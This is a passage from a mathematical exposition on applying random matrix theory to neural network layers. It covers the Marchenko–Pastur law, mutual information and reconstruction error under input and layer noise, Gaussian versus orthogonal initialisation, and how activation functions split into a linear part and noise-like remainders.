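# Random matrix theory as a tool for analysing what neural network layers preserve under noisy inputs

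## Layers, noise and random weights

Random matrix theory is the branch of probability that studies large matrices whose entries are random numbers. Most of its results concern eigenvalues and singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks the vectors it multiplies. The subject grew out of statistics and nuclear physics, and *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews its later use in radio engineering and in the study of neural networks. Before training, a network's weight matrices are random, so the theory can predict how much of a noisy input gets through each one without running the network.

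### What a layer computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A layer takes in a list of $d$ numbers, the vector $x$, and puts out a list of $m$ numbers, the vector $y$. For a photograph, $x$ might hold the brightness of each pixel. The layer forms $m$ different weighted sums of the inputs and applies a simple function $\varphi$, the activation function, to each sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights fill a table with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, the weight matrix $W$, and the whole computation is

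$$y=\varphi(Wx).$$

Here $d$ is the input dimension and $m$ is the width of the layer. Real layers usually also add a constant to each sum, which the theory mostly leaves out. A layer without an activation function is linear.

Training changes $W$ in small steps to improve the network's answers. If $W$ started as a constant matrix, all $m$ sums would be equal, training would usually correct them all in the same way, and the layer would keep behaving as if it had a single output. Programmers avoid this with random initialisation, drawing every entry of $W$ independently from a distribution with mean zero. This is common practice even though, according to *The Dynamics of Learning* (2018), it may degrade the network's performance.

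The weight matrix $W$ is drawn at random once. The same $W$ then multiplies every input and can be inspected directly, whereas the noise is drawn anew for each input. Ge and colleagues suggest that training may add only a low-rank change to the starting matrix, meaning a change confined to a few directions, but this is a conjecture that only measurement can settle.

### Singular values as gains

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and the weight matrix

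$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 1.6\\ 0.4 & -0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ maps the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to (2, 0). It maps the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), also of length 1, to (0, 0.5). So $W$ doubles the length of inputs along the first direction and halves the length of inputs along the second. Every other input is a combination of these two. The gains, 2 and 0.5, are the singular values of $W$.

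Any matrix, whatever its shape, has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, each with its own gain. If $m$ is smaller than $d$, at least $d-m$ of the input directions have gain zero, so any input along them is lost. The squares of the gains are the eigenvalues of the square matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$, and theorems are usually stated in terms of these squares.

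The word spectrum covers the singular values of a matrix and also the eigenvalues of two matrices built from data. Suppose the columns of an $m\times N$ matrix $Y$ are the layer's outputs for $N$ input examples. When the outputs have mean zero, $YY^{\mathsf T}/N$ is their covariance matrix, which measures how the output coordinates vary together. The Gram matrix $Y^{\mathsf T}Y/N$ measures how similar the outputs are for different examples. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

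### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If each entry of $W$ has variance $1/m$, the squared gains average 1, so the layer on average keeps the squared length of its input, but individual gains can still be far from 1. Grenander and Silverstein (1977), in *Spectral Analysis of Networks with Random Topologies*, first conjectured that nearly all the gains would be close to 1. They were modelling the wiring of a young brain with random connections of strength +1 or −1, and they reasoned that such a network should treat all input patterns alike. They then generated networks with 40 inputs and plotted the eigenvalues. With as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvalues spread out widely, in much the same shape on every draw. With 5, 10 and 20 outputs per input, they moved closer to 1. Grenander and Silverstein dropped the conjecture and proved what the shape was.

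They had rediscovered the Marchenko–Pastur law. Write $\gamma=d/m$ for the ratio of inputs to outputs, and let $d$ and $m$ grow together with $\gamma$ fixed, which is the proportional limit. (Where the number of examples matters, $N$ grows in proportion too.) The squared singular values $\lambda$ then settle into a distribution with density

$$f(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

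between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero density outside them. If $\gamma$ is above 1 there is also a lump of weight $1-1/\gamma$ at exactly zero, for the input directions that a narrow layer cannot pass on.

A layer with four outputs per input ($\gamma=1/4$) has gains between 0.5 and 1.5. A layer with four inputs per output ($\gamma=4$) loses three quarters of the input directions and amplifies the rest by factors between 1 and 3. A square layer ($\gamma=1$) has gains from 0 to 2, and about 31% of its directions shrink to less than half their length, even though the average squared gain is still 1. Many programs draw the weights with variance $1/d$ instead of $1/m$, which divides every squared gain by $\gamma$ and changes nothing else.

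The law is a theorem that requires only independent entries with mean zero and the same variance. Tulino and Verdú (2004), in *Random Matrix Theory and Wireless Communications*, single out three features that matter to engineers and also apply to layers. First, the limit does not depend on the shape of the entries' distribution, so Gaussian weights and coin-flip weights give the same spectrum. Second, the histogram of a single draw converges to the limit without averaging, so the law can be applied to one particular network at initialisation. Third, convergence is fast. Engineers then expected arrays of 8 to 16 antennas to be about the largest feasible in the foreseeable future, and Tulino and Verdú found the limit an excellent approximation at even smaller sizes. Layers with hundreds or thousands of outputs are easily large enough for the approximation to be good. Ge and colleagues plot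 the eigenvalues of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,000 columns ($\gamma=1/2$), and the histogram follows the curve between its edges at about 0.09 and 2.91.

Textbook statistics usually keeps $d$ fixed while $m$ grows. In that limit $\gamma$ goes to zero, both edges approach 1, and the first guess of Grenander and Silverstein holds. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, warn that intuitions from this regime can mislead badly in modern networks, where the relevant dimensions are large and comparable. The Marchenko–Pastur law also assumes that the entries of $W$ are independent, but training can make them depend on one another. A spike, which is an isolated eigenvalue outside the edges, is a sign of structure that independent entries would not produce.

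### Mutual information, and why it needs noise

To say how much of an input survives a layer one needs a measure. The standard one is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. In symbols,

$$I(x;y)=h(y)-h(y\mid x),$$

where $h(y)$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out its distribution is, and $h(y\mid x)$ is the entropy left over for someone who already knows the input. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

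For an ordinary layer this definition gives a useless answer. An ordinary layer is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Someone who knows $x$ knows $y$ to infinitely many decimal places, $h(y\mid x)$ is minus infinity, and the mutual information is plus infinity. A single number shows how this comes about. Let $x$ be Gaussian with variance 1, multiply it by a gain $s$, and add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The mutual information is

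$$I=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $s=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to 2.3 nats. With 0.01 it is 4.6, and each further tenfold reduction in the noise adds another 2.3, without limit. At zero noise, even a gain of one millionth preserves all the information, since dividing by it recovers the input exactly.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains this for whole networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite list, the layer almost always maps different inputs to different outputs, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the list, whatever the weights. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is $\ln 4096\approx 8.3$ nats before,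 during and after training. The result also holds for narrow layers, because a deterministic network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few outputs.

Earlier studies had sorted each output into bins, computed the mutual information of the binned values, and reported that networks compress their inputs as they train. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated one such measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached the true mutual information, which stayed constant at 8.3. They argue that the binned estimate tracked how tightly inputs of the same class cluster together, which is a real effect but different from a change in mutual information.

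Their remedy was to add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden output, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it depend on the weights. To check whether this changed the network they wanted to study, they trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at several noise levels and counted the errors on held-out images, averaging over eight runs. The noiseless network made 50 errors. The count was 50 with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. On this task, then, the noisy network is a fair stand-in for the noiseless one only up to a standard deviation of about 0.1. Up to that level, its internal representations also stay similar.

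### Where the noise comes from

Noise can enter at two places, and the effect of the weights depends on which. Input noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in the dark, is already in $x$ when it reaches the layer, so every gain multiplies signal and noise alike. If a linear layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and no gain is exactly zero, the multiplication can be undone, and the output contains exactly as much information about the clean signal as the noisy input did, however small the gains are. With input noise alone, a linear layer loses information only if it maps some input directions to zero.

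Layer noise enters after the multiplication, so no gain scales it. The signal in a direction with gain 0.01 then falls below noise of size 0.1, while the signal in a direction with gain 2 stays well above it. In this case, the spread of gains under the Marchenko–Pastur law causes a loss of information. Chips that compute with analogue currents add physical noise at every step. An ordinary digital network adds almost none, so there the noise exists only in the analysis. The formulas are the same either way, but $\sigma^2$ can be measured when the noise is physical, whereas somebody has to choose it when the noise is assumed, and every finite number of nats then depends on that choice.

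### Three meanings of "preserve"

Mutual information and reconstruction error are two measures of what a layer preserves. Reconstruction error is the mean squared error of the best estimate of the input from the output. Tulino and Verdú show that, for Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction, both depend on the weights only through the singular values. For their complex signals, the information is the logarithm of a determinant; for a real layer, it is half as large. If the input has variance $v$ along a direction with gain $s$, that direction adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+s^2v/\sigma^2)$ to the information and leaves an error of $v/(1+s^2v/\sigma^2)$.

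Often, though, only one direction in the input matters, such as the difference between two classes of image, and the question is whether it still stands out in the layer's outputs. Signal alignment measures this as the squared overlap, from 0 to 1, between a leading eigenvector of the outputs and the true signal direction. Singular values cannot determine this overlap. Liao and Mahoney stress that the spectrum contains no information about eigenvectors, so classical random matrix theory, which focuses on eigenvalues, leaves out much of what machine learning needs.

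The measures disagree in the following case. Layer A is the two-by-two matrix above, with gains 2 and 0.5. Layer B multiplies both inputs by 1.1. The input is Gaussian, with variance 1 along (0.6, 0.8) and variance 1.5 along the signal direction, (0.8, −0.6). The layer noise has variance 1, and there are enough examples to know the output covariance exactly.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
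| Gain along the signal direction | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Gain along the other direction | 2 | 1.1 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Reconstruction error (average per input) | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Signal alignment | 0 | 1 |

Layer A does better on information but worse on error and alignment. Information is a sum of logarithms, so one strong direction can make up for a weak one. The error adds up the remaining variance in each direction directly, and a direction that the layer barely transmits keeps almost all of its variance. Alignment is worse because layer A amplifies the wrong direction to an output variance of 5, compared with 1.375 for the signal, so the leading eigenvector points along that direction instead of the signal.

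With the same weights but the noise variance cut from 1 to 0.1, layer A transmits 2.64 nats and layer B 2.76, and B is ahead on all three measures. If the noise level was only assumed, the ranking of the two layers depended partly on that assumption, and a comparison of this kind means little until it has been tried at more than one noise level.

### From nuclear physics to neural networks

Tulino and Verdú trace the subject back to John Wishart, who in 1928 studied random matrices of fixed size with Gaussian entries. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner replaced the intractable equations of heavy atomic nuclei with very large random symmetric matrices and found the limit of their spectrum. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the corresponding law for rectangular matrices in 1967, but for years hardly anyone noticed. Grenander and Silverstein found it again in 1977 and Kenneth Wachter in 1978,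 both unaware of the original. It appeared once more in Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, which used it to calculate how long a simple neural network takes to learn. The application closest to a noisy layer came from radio. Telatar (1999), in *Capacity of multi-antenna Gaussian channels*, studied a transmitter and a receiver with several antennas each, where the received signal is $y=Hx+n$ and the matrix $H$ holds the random gains between each pair of antennas. The singular values of $H$ split this link into parallel channels, each with its own gain, and the information that gets through is the sum over the channels. With $W$ in place of $H$, this is a linear layer with layer noise. The side conditions also fit, since Telatar assumes that the receiver knows $H$ and considers the case where $H$ is drawn at random and then stays fixed.

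Papers from 2016 to 2018 extended the analysis to layers with activation functions. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) followed signals through deep networks by averaging over their random weights. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, proved a limit for the spectrum of $\varphi(WX)$, where the columns of $X$ are the $N$ inputs and $d$, $m$ and $N$ all grow at the same rate. Their theorem holds for any activation function with bounded slope, including the ReLU and the sigmoid. In the same year, Jeffrey Pennington and Pratik Worah calculated the limiting spectrum of the Gram matrix for Gaussian weights and Gaussian data. A 2018 paper extended this work to deep networks with free probability, a calculus for combining the spectra of large random matrices that are in a suitable sense independent. *Random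 matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes both results. The deep-network calculation treated the slopes of the activation functions in each layer as independent of that layer's weights, although they depend on them. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, justified the result for Gaussian weights, and he extended the proof to other distributions in a companion paper.

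## How much a random linear layer preserves

For a linear layer, random matrix theory gives explicit formulas for the mutual information and the reconstruction error, and these formulas take only a few lines of algebra to derive. Below, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the layer noise and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of noise already in the input.

### The log-determinant formula

Let $x$ have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. The layer multiplies $x$ by an $m\times d$ matrix $W$ and adds Gaussian noise $z$, independent across outputs and with variance $\tau^2$:

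$$y=Wx+z.$$

For now, the weights can be any fixed numbers. Real layers also add a constant to each output, but this only shifts $y$ and doesn't affect the results below.

The mutual information is the entropy of $y$ minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows $x$. Both vectors involved are Gaussian, and a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix $C$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln\det(2\pi e\,C)$. The output has covariance $WW^{\mathsf T}+\tau^2 I_m$, where $I_m$ is the identity matrix. For someone who knows $x$, only the noise is still uncertain, and its covariance is $\tau^2I_m$. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

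$$I(x;y)=\tfrac12\ln\det\!\left(I_m+\frac{WW^{\mathsf T}}{\tau^2}\right).$$

A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of $WW^{\mathsf T}$ are the squared gains $s_i^2$, so

$$I(x;y)=\frac12\sum_i\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s_i^2}{\tau^2}\right).$$

This is the log-determinant formula, which is exact for any weight matrix $W$ of any size, random or not. *Neural Spectral Capacity* (Zhu, Zhao and Lu, 2026) writes out this proof for real-valued layers.

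Telatar derived the formula by splitting the layer into one channel per gain. Independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variances have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the formula depends on the layer's gains but not on the input and output directions they belong to.

The same split gives the layer's reconstruction error $e$, the average of $1/(1+s^2/\tau^2)$ over all $d$ input directions. A direction with gain $s=0$ contributes 1 to this average.

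The two measures are tied together. Write $\rho=1/\tau^2$ for the signal-to-noise ratio. Differentiating the log-determinant formula gives an identity that Tulino and Verdú note for the complex case:

$$\rho\,\frac{d}{d\rho}\,\frac{I}{d}=\tfrac12\,(1-e).$$

The information is zero when the noise is infinitely strong, so its value at a given noise level can be calculated from the reconstruction errors at that level and all higher ones.

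### Putting in the Marchenko–Pastur law

Now draw the weights at random, independently, with mean zero and variance $1/m$. In the proportional limit the squared gains follow the Marchenko–Pastur density $f$ with $\gamma=d/m$, and the sum over gains becomes an integral:

$$\frac{I}{d}\;\to\;\frac12\int\ln(1+\rho\lambda)\,f(\lambda)\,d\lambda .$$

If the layer is narrower than its input, the directions with gain zero contribute nothing.

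The integral has a closed form, but the reconstruction error is an easier way in, and for a square layer it takes one quadratic equation. Consider a single input coordinate, $x_1$. It reaches the outputs through the first column of $W$, mixed with the layer noise and with all the other coordinates, and for anyone estimating $x_1$ those other coordinates are just more noise. The error of the best estimate is $1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the strength of $x_1$ relative to this combined noise. The first column is independent of the other columns and has length close to 1. In a large layer, $q$ therefore settles at the average, over all $m$ output directions, of one divided by the combined noise variance, which is $\tau^2+\lambda$ in a direction that the other columns stretch by $\lambda$. In a square layer the values of $\lambda$ are the squared gains themselves, give or take one column in many, so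 the average is $\rho e$. That makes

$$e=\frac{1}{1+\rho e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{\sqrt{1+4\rho}-1}{2\rho}.$$

The step in which $q$ settles at an average is a theorem. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Random Matrices* (Verdú, 2006) lists it along with the equation for non-square layers, $e=1/(1+\rho\eta)$ with $\eta=1-\gamma+\gamma e$. Here $\eta$ is the fraction of its signal-to-noise ratio that a coordinate keeps after interference from the others. In a square layer, $\eta$ equals $e$.

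Solving the equation for a general $\gamma$ and integrating the error over $\ln\rho$ gives the closed forms. Put

$$F=\left(\sqrt{\rho(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2+1}-\sqrt{\rho(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2+1}\right)^2 .$$

Then

$$\frac{I}{d}\to\frac12\left[\ln\!\left(1+\rho-\frac F4\right)+\frac1\gamma\ln\!\left(1+\gamma\rho-\frac F4\right)-\frac{F}{4\gamma\rho}\right],\qquad e\to1-\frac{F}{4\gamma\rho}.$$

These are the formulas of Tulino and Verdú, restated per input dimension and halved for real signals. For weights with variance $1/d$, $\rho$ becomes $\rho/\gamma$ throughout. The square case appeared earlier, in Telatar's 1999 article. He at first had only the integral, and he writes that the closed form was pointed out to him shortly before publication.

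For a square layer with layer noise of variance 1, $\gamma=\rho=1$ and $F/4=0.382$. The layer preserves $\tfrac12(0.481+0.481-0.382)=0.290$ nats of information per input dimension, or about 290 nats for 1,000 input dimensions. The reconstruction error is $(\sqrt5-1)/2=0.618$.

### Gaussian weights against orthogonal weights

The natural comparison is an orthogonal layer, whose gains are all 1. Programmers can produce one at initialisation by drawing a square Gaussian matrix and using QR decomposition to replace its columns, one after another, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) draws its orthogonal weights this way, and for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs it keeps only some of the rows. The entries of an orthogonal matrix still have variance $1/d$, but they are not independent, so the Marchenko–Pastur law does not apply.

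With layer noise of variance 1, a square orthogonal layer keeps $\tfrac12\ln2=0.347$ nats per dimension and has a reconstruction error of 0.5. The Gaussian layer with the same average squared gain keeps 16% less information and has 24% more error.

The gap arises because the logarithm is concave, so each further unit of squared gain adds less information than the one before. Suppose a layer has two input directions and squared gains that add up to 2. If both are 1, the information is $2\times\tfrac12\ln2=0.693$ nats. If one is 2 and the other is 0, it is $\tfrac12\ln3=0.549$ nats. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of directions, so among all square matrices with the same sum of squared weights, none preserves more information about such an input than an orthogonal one. The error $1/(1+\rho\lambda)$ is convex in the squared gain $\lambda$, so unequal gains raise it.

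How much this matters depends on the noise, and the two measures respond to it differently. For square layers:

| Layer noise $\tau^2$ | Information, orthogonal | Information, Gaussian | Error, orthogonal | Error, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.909 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 1.199 | 0.944 | 0.091 | 0.270 |
| 0.01 | 2.308 | 1.900 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

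When the noise is large, $\ln(1+\rho\lambda)$ is nearly linear in $\lambda$ over the range of gains, and the two kinds of weights preserve almost the same amount of information. As the noise shrinks, $\ln(1+\rho\lambda)$ approaches $\ln\rho+\ln\lambda$. The average of $\ln\lambda$ under the square Marchenko–Pastur law is −1, so the Gaussian layer's shortfall approaches half a nat per dimension. The total information keeps growing, so this shortfall becomes a shrinking fraction of it.

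At $\tau^2=0.01$ the Gaussian layer's reconstruction error is almost ten times the orthogonal layer's, because some of its directions have tiny gains. The gains of a large square Gaussian layer have density $\sqrt{4-s^2}/\pi$ between 0 and 2. This is about 0.64 near zero, so a fraction of roughly $0.64\,\tau$ of the directions have gains below $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ that is 6% of directions, and in each of them the error is more than half of the variance. As $\tau$ shrinks, the orthogonal layer's error falls in proportion to $\tau^2$, but the Gaussian layer's falls only in proportion to $\tau$.

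Much of this penalty is specific to square layers, so making a Gaussian layer wider gives most of the benefit of orthogonal weights. With four outputs per input and weights of variance $1/m$, the smallest gain is 0.5. At $\tau^2=1$, the Gaussian layer then keeps 0.331 nats per dimension, compared with 0.347 for a layer with equal gains, and its error is 0.531, compared with 0.5.

### When the input is already noisy

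Now let the layer receive $x+n$ instead of $x$, where $n$ is Gaussian input noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, so that $y=W(x+n)+z$. The quantity of interest is still the information about the clean signal $x$. The output has covariance $(1+\sigma^2)WW^{\mathsf T}+\tau^2I_m$. For someone who knows $x$, the uncertainty that remains has covariance $\sigma^2WW^{\mathsf T}+\tau^2I_m$, which depends on the weights because the layer multiplies the input noise too. Subtracting the entropies as before gives

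$$I(x;y)=\frac12\sum_i\ln\frac{(1+\sigma^2)s_i^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2s_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

A direction with gain $s$ now has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s^2/(\sigma^2s^2+\tau^2)$. Raising the gain improves this ratio, but never beyond $1/\sigma^2$, the ratio in the noisy input itself. No direction can therefore carry more than $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)$ nats of information.

Without layer noise the gain cancels, so every direction with a gain above zero carries exactly this maximum. A layer at least as wide as its input therefore loses nothing if it has no zero gains, which is true of a square Gaussian matrix with probability 1. A layer half as wide as its input has nonzero gains in at most half of the input directions, and if it reaches that limit it keeps exactly half of the information. In both cases the shape of the spectrum doesn't matter. *Replica symmetric evaluation of the information transfer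 in a two-layer network* uses the same fact as a check in modelling two cell populations: linear output cells should carry as much information as the input cells when the output noise is much smaller than the input noise.

Whether $\tau^2$ is small enough depends on the gain. A direction keeps close to its maximum only if $s^2$ is well above $\tau^2/\sigma^2$. For $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.01$, a gain of 1 meets this condition but a gain of 0.1 does not. When the input is noisier, weaker gains are enough because there is less fine detail to lose.

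When both noises have variance 1, the noisy input contains $\tfrac12\ln2=0.347$ nats per dimension about the clean signal. A square orthogonal layer reduces this to $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac32=0.203$. For Gaussian weights, the formula above is the difference of two log-determinant terms, with $\rho=(1+\sigma^2)/\tau^2=2$ and $\rho=\sigma^2/\tau^2=1$. The closed form gives 0.443 and 0.290 for these terms, so 0.153 nats per dimension remain. The orthogonal layer therefore keeps 58% of the available information, and the Gaussian layer keeps 44%. The reconstruction error of the clean signal rises from 0.5 for the noisy input to 0.667 after the orthogonal layer and 0.75 after the Gaussian one.

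The information in a single direction is still a concave function of $s^2$, so equal gains are still best when the sum of squared weights is fixed. The information also depends on width. The table gives it in nats per input dimension for $\sigma^2=1$ and weights of variance $1/d$. "Equal gains" means orthogonal columns or rows, depending on the shape, scaled to the same average squared weight.

| Outputs per input | No layer noise | $\tau^2=1$, equal gains | $\tau^2=1$, Gaussian weights |
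|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.294 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.153 |
| ½ | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.089 |

The wide layer does well because each input direction reaches four times as many outputs. The signal adds up across them, while the layer noise partly averages out because it is independent from output to output. This depends on how the weights scale with the width. If their variance is $1/m$, they shrink as the layer widens, and the Gaussian layer with four outputs per input keeps only 0.190 nats. A claim that wide random layers resist noise is therefore incomplete unless it gives the variance of the weights. When there is no layer noise, widening the layer doesn't help, since a square layer already passes on everything.

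### Which assumptions can go

The calculation has assumed a Gaussian input, Gaussian noise, independent weights and a large layer.

If the input is not Gaussian but still has independent coordinates of variance 1, the log-determinant formula gives an upper limit on the mutual information. This is because a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given covariance, so any other input with the same covariance makes the output less uncertain. The limit can be far too high when the noise is small. For example, an input whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 contains at most $\ln2=0.693$ nats per dimension, yet the formula gives 4.6 for an orthogonal layer with $\tau^2=0.0001$. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a more general formula, which depends on the input distribution through the mutual information between one coordinate and the same coordinate with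 Gaussian noise of a suitable strength added. For a Gaussian input it reduces to the average of $\tfrac12\ln(1+\lambda/\tau^2)$. The reconstruction error formula stays correct for the best linear estimate even when the input is not Gaussian, though a nonlinear estimate may do better.

Tanner and Ughi (2021) prove in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations* that if a layer's input is Gaussian, the mutual information between its input and output is at least the value computed by treating the two as jointly Gaussian with the same covariances. The log-determinant formula is therefore a lower bound on the information preserved when the layer noise has variance $\tau^2$ but is not Gaussian.

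The weights need not be Gaussian either, as Telatar remarks, because the Marchenko–Pastur law does not depend on the shape of their distribution. The analysis is harder when the weights are not independent. Hachem, Loubaton and Najim survey extensions to radio links whose gains are correlated or have nonzero means. Explicit formulas are rare in these cases, and the result is usually a set of equations that must be solved numerically. An orthogonal matrix has dependent entries but is easy to analyse, because its singular values all equal 1.

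The formula is exact only in the limit of large layers, but this is the least of its limitations. Zhu and colleagues, who use the formula to score network designs before training, compared the limit with the value computed from the singular values of actual random matrices. The relative error was below 0.4% when the smaller dimension was 128, and about 0.01% when it was 1,024. It falls in proportion to one over the size because the total deviation does not grow. By a theorem of Zhidong Bai and Jack Silverstein, that deviation converges to a Gaussian variable with a fixed mean and variance. For square Gaussian layers with $\tau^2=1$, its standard deviation is about 0.3 nats. Such a layer with 1,000 inputs thus passes on 290 nats, and redrawing the weights changes this by a fraction of a nat.

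The limit for large square matrices is close to the average even for a 1×1 matrix. Telatar tabulates a link with one transmitter and one receiver, where the matrix is a single complex number. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the average information is 0.596 nats, compared with a limit of 0.580. The information for a single draw of a matrix this small can still be far from the limit.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions

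Real inputs are rarely isotropic (equally variable in all directions). In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a few broad patterns vary much more than fine ones. Let the input be Gaussian with covariance matrix $T$, whose eigenvalues $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are the variances along the input's principal directions. With layer noise only, the information is now $\tfrac12\ln\det(I_m+WTW^{\mathsf T}/\tau^2)$. This depends on how $W$ is oriented relative to $T$, so the gains alone do not determine it.

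With random weights the orientation averages out. A Gaussian matrix has the same distribution after any rotation of the input, so only the eigenvalues of $T$ can matter, and Verdú states the limit for independent weights of any distribution. With weights of variance $1/m$, the fraction $\eta$ now solves

$$\eta=1-\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{d}\sum_k\frac{1}{1+\rho\eta v_k},$$

and the information is

$$\frac Id\to\frac12\left[\frac1d\sum_k\ln(1+\rho\eta v_k)+\frac1\gamma\left(\ln\frac1\eta+\eta-1\right)\right].$$

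As in the single-coordinate case, each principal direction can be treated separately. Its signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by the common factor $\eta$, leaving an error of $v_k/(1+\rho\eta v_k)$. The theorem requires $T$ to be independent of $W$, which is true at initialisation but not once training has fitted the weights to the data.

Telatar proved that, on average over Gaussian weights, no input with a given total variance gets more information through than an isotropic one. But the disadvantage of Gaussian weights relative to orthogonal ones shrinks when the variance sits in a few directions. For a square layer with 1,000 inputs that vary in only 100 directions, with variance 10 in each and $\tau^2=1$, an orthogonal layer passes on 119.9 nats and a Gaussian one 117.8. That is a loss of under 2%, compared with 16% for an isotropic input of the same total variance. The loss is small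 because only the part of $W$ that acts on those 100 directions matters. That part has ten outputs per input, and its squared gains lie between 0.47 and 1.73, so none is near zero.

A matrix fitted to the input can pass on more information than random weights can. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) finds that, when the total variance of the outputs is fixed, the linear transformation that passes on the most information is one that whitens the input. It sends each principal direction to its own output and rescales so that all outputs have the same variance. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1.8 and half have 0.2, in a square layer with $\tau^2=1$. The three layers below have the same total signal variance at the output.

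| Weights | Information per dimension | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| Orthogonal | 0.303 | 0.405 |
| Whitening | 0.347 | 0.500 |

Whitening requires the covariance of the data, so random initialisation does not produce it, and how far training aligns weights with data has to be measured. Whitening multiplies the weak directions by 2.24 and the strong ones by 0.75, which recovers detail that the noise would otherwise have hidden but increases the error in the directions where most of the variance lies. Its total reconstruction error is larger than that of the orthogonal layer and slightly larger than that of the Gaussian layer.

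## What activation functions do to the information

The formulas for linear layers don't apply to a layer with a nonlinear activation function, because $\varphi(Wx)$ is not a matrix times the input. Random matrix theory handles this by splitting each output into a part proportional to its weighted sum and a remainder. In a large random layer, the remainder affects the spectrum as independent noise would, so the nonlinear layer has the same limiting spectrum as a linear layer with the right amount of layer noise. This replacement is called Gaussian equivalence. The linear share $b^2$ of the activation function alone determines the amount of noise.

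### Splitting an output in two

Draw the weights with variance $1/d$, and let the input have independent coordinates with variance 1. Each weighted sum $g$ is then close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Shift and rescale the activation function so that its output also has mean 0 and variance 1, and write it as a straight line plus whatever the line misses:

$$\varphi(g)=b\,g+r(g),\qquad b=\mathbb E[g\,\varphi(g)].$$

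This choice of $b$ gives the best-fitting line. The remainder $r(g)$ has mean zero and variance $1-b^2$ and is uncorrelated with $g$, so $b^2$ is the fraction of the output variance that comes from the linear term.

The sign function outputs ±1, which has variance 1, and $g\,\mathrm{sign}(g)=|g|$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so $b^2=2/\pi\approx0.64$. For the ReLU, $g\max(g,0)$ equals $g^2$ when $g$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it averages ½, which is the unscaled slope. The ReLU's output has mean square ½ and mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so its variance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. Dividing the squared slope, ¼, by this variance gives $b^2\approx0.73$. For the absolute value, $g|g|$ averages zero, so $b^2=0$.

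For tanh, Liao and Mahoney calculate a best-fitting slope of 0.606. The slope of tanh at any point is $1-\tanh^2$, so its mean square output is $1-0.606=0.394$, and $b^2=0.606^2/0.394\approx0.93$. This value holds only for sums with variance 1. Small weights keep tanh on the nearly straight part of its curve, where $b^2$ approaches 1, and very large weights bring it close to the sign function. For the ReLU, the sign function and the absolute value, the linear share of each function doesn't change with scale.

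### Why the remainder acts like noise

The remainder $r(g)$ can be called noise even though the input determines it completely. The spectrum of the outputs depends only on how similar the outputs are for different examples, and in those similarities the remainder is hard to tell from noise.

The argument uses the Hermite polynomials, one of each degree, which are uncorrelated with one another when their argument is a standard Gaussian. Any reasonable activation function is a sum of them with coefficients $a_1=b,\ a_2,\ a_3,\dots$, and after the rescaling above the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Take two input examples, and let $c$ be the correlation between their weighted sums over the random draw of the weights. The average product of the two outputs is then

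$$\mathbb E[\varphi(g_1)\varphi(g_2)]=b^2c+a_2^2c^2+a_3^2c^3+\cdots$$

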